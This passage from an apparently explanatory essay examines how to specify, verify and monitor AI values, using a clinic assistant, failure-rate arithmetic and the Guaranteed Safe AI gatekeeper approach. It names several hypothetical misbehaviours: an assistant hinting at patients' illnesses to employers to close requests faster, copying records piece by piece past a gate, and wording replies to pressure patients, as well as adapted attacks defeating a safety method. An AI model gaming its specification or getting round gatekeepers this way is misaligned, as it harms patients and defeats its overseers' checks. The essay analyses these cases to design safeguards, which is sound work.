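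The system intervenes only when events approach one of these limits. This resembles forward invariance, with a safe set of societal states in which moral progress remains possible.

The proposal acknowledges that the constraints have moral content of their own, so the approach still relies on fixed values. It states them more generally, which means more people might agree on them but makes them harder to formalise. Under the constraint "avoid irreversible changes", someone still has to decide which changes matter, because every disclosure is irreversible, including the one that saves the unconscious patient's life. Someone must also decide what counts as moral evidence, and a capable system could steer people's values by choosing which evidence they see. The proposed safeguards include independent validators and an explicit ban on manipulation, but "manipulation" would then need to be encoded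 too.

The author describes a trade-off between fidelity and plasticity. Detailed values preserve more of what people care about today, but they adapt badly and make any error permanent. General values tolerate errors better, but they may slowly turn into something people today would reject. The clinic faces a small version of this choice. If it fixes "never sell a diagnosis to an employer", the rule won't stop it from selling to a data broker. If it fixes only "a panel of patients must approve every change to the privacy rules", the rules can adapt to cover data brokers. But after ten changes, all approved by the panel, there may be little privacy left.

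The case for fixed prohibitions is strongest where someone stands to gain from an exception. If an assistant will sell diagnoses given a good enough argument, employers have a reason to look for one. An assistant that can't tell good moral arguments from clever ones is safer if it refuses to consider them. Yudkowsky recognises the appeal of an absolute ban on killing humans for a similar reason, since any loophole might be used wrongly. He also tests the ban with the case of a doctor who ends a terminally ill patient's life at the patient's informed request. A fixed rule will get some cases like this wrong, which may be acceptable for a few acts, particularly if the mistakes are rare and refusing does little harm.

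Fixed rules also let other people plan. A patient who knows that the assistant can never sell her diagnosis can speak freely to her doctor. She can't rely in the same way on a system designed to follow its best current moral theory.

Deciding who may revise a value resolves much of the dispute. The clinic can fix the ban on selling diagnoses for the assistant, so that no user, argument or training run can alter it, while the clinic and its patients keep the power to revise it. The clinic could also make rules harder to loosen than to tighten. Tightening a rule might need one manager's approval, since the clinic can easily reverse the change. Loosening one might need the patients' panel, a waiting period and a fresh round of tests, because a diagnosis that has reached an employer can't be taken back.

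Some disagreement would remain even then. People who expect AI systems to become better moral reasoners than humans will object that human control over revisions could preserve human errors. Others will reply that nobody can yet check a claim of better moral reasoning well enough to act on it. The argument for human control is much easier to accept for a clinic's assistant, because the patients can say whether a new rule protects them.

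## Combining the checks into one argument

The clinic's evidence can now include a proof about its gate, labelled conversations for its classifier, patients' judgments of its rule, and tests to repeat after each update. A patient deciding what to tell her doctor wants to know how often the system as a whole will fail her.

### Adding up the failure rates

For each of the four links (meaning, grounding, preservation and durability), the clinic can estimate the share of situations in which it fails. If each link fails in at most 1% of situations, at least one of them fails in at most

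1% + 1% + 1% + 1% = 4%

of situations, so all four hold in at least 96%. Mathematicians call this the union bound. It holds however the failures are related. If they never coincide, the figure is exactly 96%, and if they always coincide, it is 99%. A system can also give the right answer by luck when a link has failed, for example if the rule wrongly forbids a disclosure and the classifier doesn't notice it. So 96% is a floor.

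The sum shows where more work would help. A proof can remove the 1% error from preservation, provided its assumptions hold, but that raises the floor only to 97%. If the rule is wrong in 10% of situations, no proof can raise the floor above 90%. The rates can be added only if they all refer to the same mix of situations, so a 1% error rate on staff emails can't be added to a 1% error rate on telephone calls.

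Suppose the clinic is 95% confident of each 1% figure. By the same reasoning, the chance that at least one figure is too low could be as high as 20%, so the clinic can be only 80% confident of the total. To be 95% confident of the total, it needs 98.75% confidence in each figure. That raises the number of tests per link from 299 to 437, assuming no test fails.

Backup checks can quickly lower the failure rate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), states that if two redundant components each fail at most once in *n* cases, and their failures are independent, both fail at most once in *n*² cases. Two independent classifiers that each miss 1% of disclosures would both miss only 0.01%. But two classifiers trained on the same labels would probably both miss the reply about the oncology ward.

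### What a clean run of tests shows

The clinic can also test the whole system at once by comparing what the assistant does with what patients would accept. Suppose it runs 3,000 independent tests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The clinic can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, *n* independent tests with no failures give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*.

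At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 failures a day. To bound the rate at one failure a day, the clinic would need about three million tests without a failure. At a minute each, judging them would take one person 50,000 hours, or more than 25 years of full-time work.

Dalrymple and colleagues use a similar example, in which a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening. They conclude that its failure rate is "probably" less than one per million miles. The qualifier is needed because a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of covering the distance without a failure. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the rate is three failures per million miles. They add that even their conclusion could stop being true if human drivers got used to self-driving cars and became more aggressive around them.

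The tests also have to be independent. If the clinic makes 3,000 tests by writing ten variants of each of 300 conversations, it may learn little more than it would from 300 tests, and the bound could be closer to 1%.

### When an agent searches for the best action

These figures describe situations that arise by chance. A planning agent may consider thousands of actions, discard the ones its rule forbids, and choose the remaining action that best serves its goal. Suppose that one in every 1,000 actions the rule permits should be forbidden.

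| Permitted actions searched | Expected number of errors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The table assumes that the actions are independent. Real candidates often resemble one another, so an agent may find no errors in one search and dozens in the next.

An agent that picked permitted actions at random would still choose a wrongly permitted one only once in 1,000 times. But if the clinic rewards its assistant for closing requests quickly, hinting at a patient's illness may satisfy an employer faster than any proper answer. When the wrongly permitted actions score higher than all others, an assistant that searches 10,000 permitted actions will almost always choose one, even though its rule is correct for 99.9% of permitted actions. To keep the chance of finding any error below 1%, the rule's error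 rate would have to be about one in a million.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, introduced in 1975. Dalrymple and colleagues quote a common version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if the system it constrains is good at planning. BarrierSteer had this problem on one model, where adapted attacks often succeeded although the standard tests had found no harmful output.

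Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list several ways in which optimisation can spoil a measure, drawing on earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant. All of them could affect the clinic's classifier:

- Selection favours errors of measurement. Of 10,000 messages, those that look most harmless will include some the classifier has misread.
- The search reaches unfamiliar territory, such as odd phrasings that were not in the training data.
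- Acting on the measure breaks the connection that made it useful. If harmless messages in the training data usually ended with "kind regards", the assistant could lower a message's score by adding those words.
- Other people adapt. Employers learn which questions get an answer.

Sienicki and Sienicki caution that not every measure fails in these ways, and that stronger optimisation doesn't always make the result worse.

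### Which omissions matter

Every specification leaves something out. Sienicki and Sienicki separate harmless mismatches from consequential defects by asking whether optimising the stated criterion can select behaviour that people would reject. A criterion that gives every option twice the score people would give it is numerically wrong but harmless, because it ranks the options in the same order.

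Suppose the clinic tells its assistant to close as many employers' requests as it can while keeping `disclosed` false.

| Policy | Requests closed per hour | Acceptable to patients? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, and offer a letter confirming the absence | 12 | yes |
| Refuse | 15 | yes |
| Hint at the illness without naming it | 20 | no |

The criterion doesn't mention hints or letters. Leaving out hints matters because patients reject the highest-scoring policy. If the clinic fixes that omission, the best remaining policy is a plain refusal. Patients might prefer the letter, but they accept the refusal, so the clinic can leave letters out.

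A defect of this kind doesn't prove that the assistant will misbehave. The assistant may never discover the hint, or another safeguard may block the misbehaviour. Still, the test is practical, because the clinic can use a capable model to search for the highest-scoring behaviour and then show the results to patients.

Sienicki and Sienicki also prove that optimising a criterion with a small error can be safe. Suppose people would score every policy from 0 to 100, and the criterion is never more than 3 points off. The policy that scores highest on the criterion might be overrated by 3 points and the best policy underrated by 3, so the selected policy is at most 6 points worse than the best. However, the 3-point limit must hold for *every* policy the assistant could adopt. An average error of 3 points on tested policies is not enough, because the search may find a policy where the error is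 50.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest reducing the pressure by using specifications that a system can satisfy completely. For example, a system can fully satisfy "never name an illness to an employer", whereas "reveal as little as possible" always rewards further effort. This helps only if the system has no other goal that pushes it against the limit. The clinic's assistant could satisfy its rule completely and still look for hints, because it also had the goal of closing requests.

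### Guaranteed Safe AI

The main proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a way to organise evidence of this kind. A system qualifies as "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee produced by three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
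- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, by a proof or by a bound on the probability of failure.

In many designs, a gatekeeper between the AI system and the world releases an output only if the verifier approves it, so the system itself can remain a black box.

The specification corresponds to the meaning link, the world model to much of grounding, and the verifier to preservation. For durability, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong and keeping a trustworthy backup ready to take over. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it stops unless someone verifies it again.

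The world model allows a guarantee about outcomes instead of outputs. The variable `disclosed` describes the text of a message, but whether an employer learns of an illness also depends on what the employer already knows and can infer. A world model for the clinic would have to represent this, and because it can't do so exactly, it should err on the side of caution, perhaps by treating any mention of a ward, a drug or a regular appointment as revealing an illness. The assistant would then withhold some harmless information too.

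Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on a scale. The scale for specifications runs from no specification, through rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets, to a complete encoding of everything people might want. The clinic's rule is about halfway up, where the top of the specification is written in logic but neural networks connect its terms to the world. The scale for verifiers runs from no quantitative guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read. Tests alone, however many, don't reach the levels that they count as a strong guarantee.

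A guarantee can account for the chance that the world model is wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The drop over longer plans is one reason to approve systems for short periods.

### Can anyone model the harm?

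Critics doubt that the specification and the world model can be good enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the harms people fear most occur in a world too complicated to reduce to symbols. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This ruled out certain bugs, but it didn't guarantee that every transistor would work or that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

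Biology is harder because, Dickson says, a computer would have to simulate a human body for years to predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone. In 2022, researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Misinformation may be harder still because even its definition is disputed. For example, a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context. Of these examples, misinformation is the closest to privacy and autonomy.

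Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied to the critics in a post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann mainly argues that a model can be true without being exact. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature may be enough to prove that a machine won't overheat. Similarly, one could show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a body, by checking each of the virus's proteins against those on the surface of human cells and showing that none could get the virus inside. Ammann accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

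Steve Omohundro, another co-author, gave a different answer in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would draw up a list of approved DNA sequences, and a gatekeeper would stop synthesis machines from making anything else. This is much easier to verify, because people have already made the difficult judgement and the gatekeeper only checks the list. It is also less ambitious than an example in the 2024 paper, in which an AI system would verify that a sequence's risk was below a set limit.

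The replies are convincing for power grids, supply chains and approved lists. For values, Ammann concedes most of the point, saying that the approach suits areas that science understands well. Ammann doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. One critic, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, complained in the comments that advocates defend the method's feasibility by restricting it to closed domains, but argue for its importance by citing the dangers of general AI.

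A system's guarantee depends on the world model, and a monitor can detect that the model is wrong. So the same critic's objection that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real is weaker than the earlier one. But monitoring works best when a backup can still repair the situation. The clinic can't take back a diagnosis, so its monitor has to act before the message is sent.

### Where the work stands in 2026

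The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

In November 2025, ARIA dropped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. In May 2026, Ammann, by then programme director, updated the programme's thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. The update moves the £18 million set aside for that training to open-source tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely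 than before. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

These changes show that both sides were partly right. The advocates expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and it has, as Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries show. Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, but expected modelling and specification to remain difficult. The programme is starting with software, whose behaviour is far easier to model than a patient's conversation. Ammann writes that as proof becomes easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore also funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and research on how groups with different preferences can agree on a specification.

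The *Singapore Consensus*, which sets out research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed in April 2025, places this work similarly. Its section on building trustworthy systems starts with specification and validation, then turns to design and verification. One of its priorities is to attack the specification itself by looking for loopholes under unusual or hostile conditions, whereas developers usually attack only the finished system. It calls disagreement between people about how AI should behave "fundamentally unsolvable", but says that voting and similar methods can manage it in ways people accept. It also says that existing methods could not give strong assurances about how the most advanced models behave. The proofs Claude has written since then are about ordinary software, so they don't change that conclusion.

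### A template for the claim

The *Singapore Consensus* recommends safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptably low. A claim that an encoding tracks a value needs a small safety case too. It should state the claim's scope, the evidence for each link in the argument, the known counterexamples, who validated the encoding, and what would justify withdrawing the claim.

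The table fills in this template with invented evidence for two claims the clinic might make. One is the rule `always (dangerous_action -> authorized)`, and the other is that the assistant respects patients' autonomy.

| | Authorisation before a dangerous action | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Deleting records, sending them outside the clinic and changing prescriptions, using the assistant's own tools | Conversations in which a patient chooses between treatments her doctor has offered |
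| Meaning | Patients and staff agree on the list of actions and on who may approve each one | Judges disagree about 15 of 100 cases, mostly on whether the assistant may recommend a treatment |
| Grounding | The gate reads the name of the tool and a signed approval from the login system | A classifier looks for pressure and missing options, and is wrong about 8 of 200 conversations |
| Preservation | A proof that no listed tool runs without an unused approval for that action and that record | A proof that the assistant books only the treatment the patient has selected, but none about what it says |
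| Durability | The proof runs again after every change to the gate, and new tools count as dangerous until someone reviews them | The conversation tests run again after every update, with new cases each year |
| Known counterexamples | A doctor approves without reading; the assistant copies a record piece by piece into appointment notes that other companies can see | The assistant names every option but makes one sound frightening; a patient wants her daughter to decide |
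| Who validated it | A patients' panel, two doctors and an outside security engineer | Patients facing such choices, who have not reached agreement |
| What would withdraw it | A listed action runs without approval, or doctors approve more than 1 in 20 planted bad requests | Patients who use the assistant choose one treatment much more often than similar patients who don't |

The authorisation claim is strong because the gate doesn't interpret any language, which makes its grounding almost as reliable as the login system. Its weak points are the people who approve requests and the boundary of the list. If a doctor clicks "approve" without reading, `authorized` becomes true and the formula is still satisfied. The planted requests test for this. The copied record is an example of a problem that the *Singapore Consensus* mentions, in which someone breaks a harmful task into steps that each look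 harmless. The clinic should therefore claim only that "no listed action runs without a valid approval", not that "the assistant can't do anything dangerous".

The evidence doesn't support the autonomy claim. However the rule classifies the 15 disputed cases, the result will conflict with some of the judges' verdicts. If those cases are representative, the conflict affects up to 15% of situations, and the classifier's errors add another 4%. Even if the other links never failed, the floor would be 81%. The clinic also has no figure for how often the assistant's words put pressure on patients. More proof work on bookings would not change this.

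The clinic can still use the rule it has proved, "The assistant never books a treatment the patient hasn't selected". This rule is narrow, useful and nearly as easy to ground as the authorisation rule. The clinic should describe it in those words rather than call it "autonomy", because it doesn't protect patients from pressure. That matters most if the clinic rewards the assistant for filling appointments. The assistant might then search for wording that makes patients choose quickly, and every booking would still match a recorded choice.

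The clinic should write down the conditions for withdrawal before it sees any results, and give someone outside the development team the power to apply them. Otherwise, whoever depends on the claim can explain away each failure as outside its scope.
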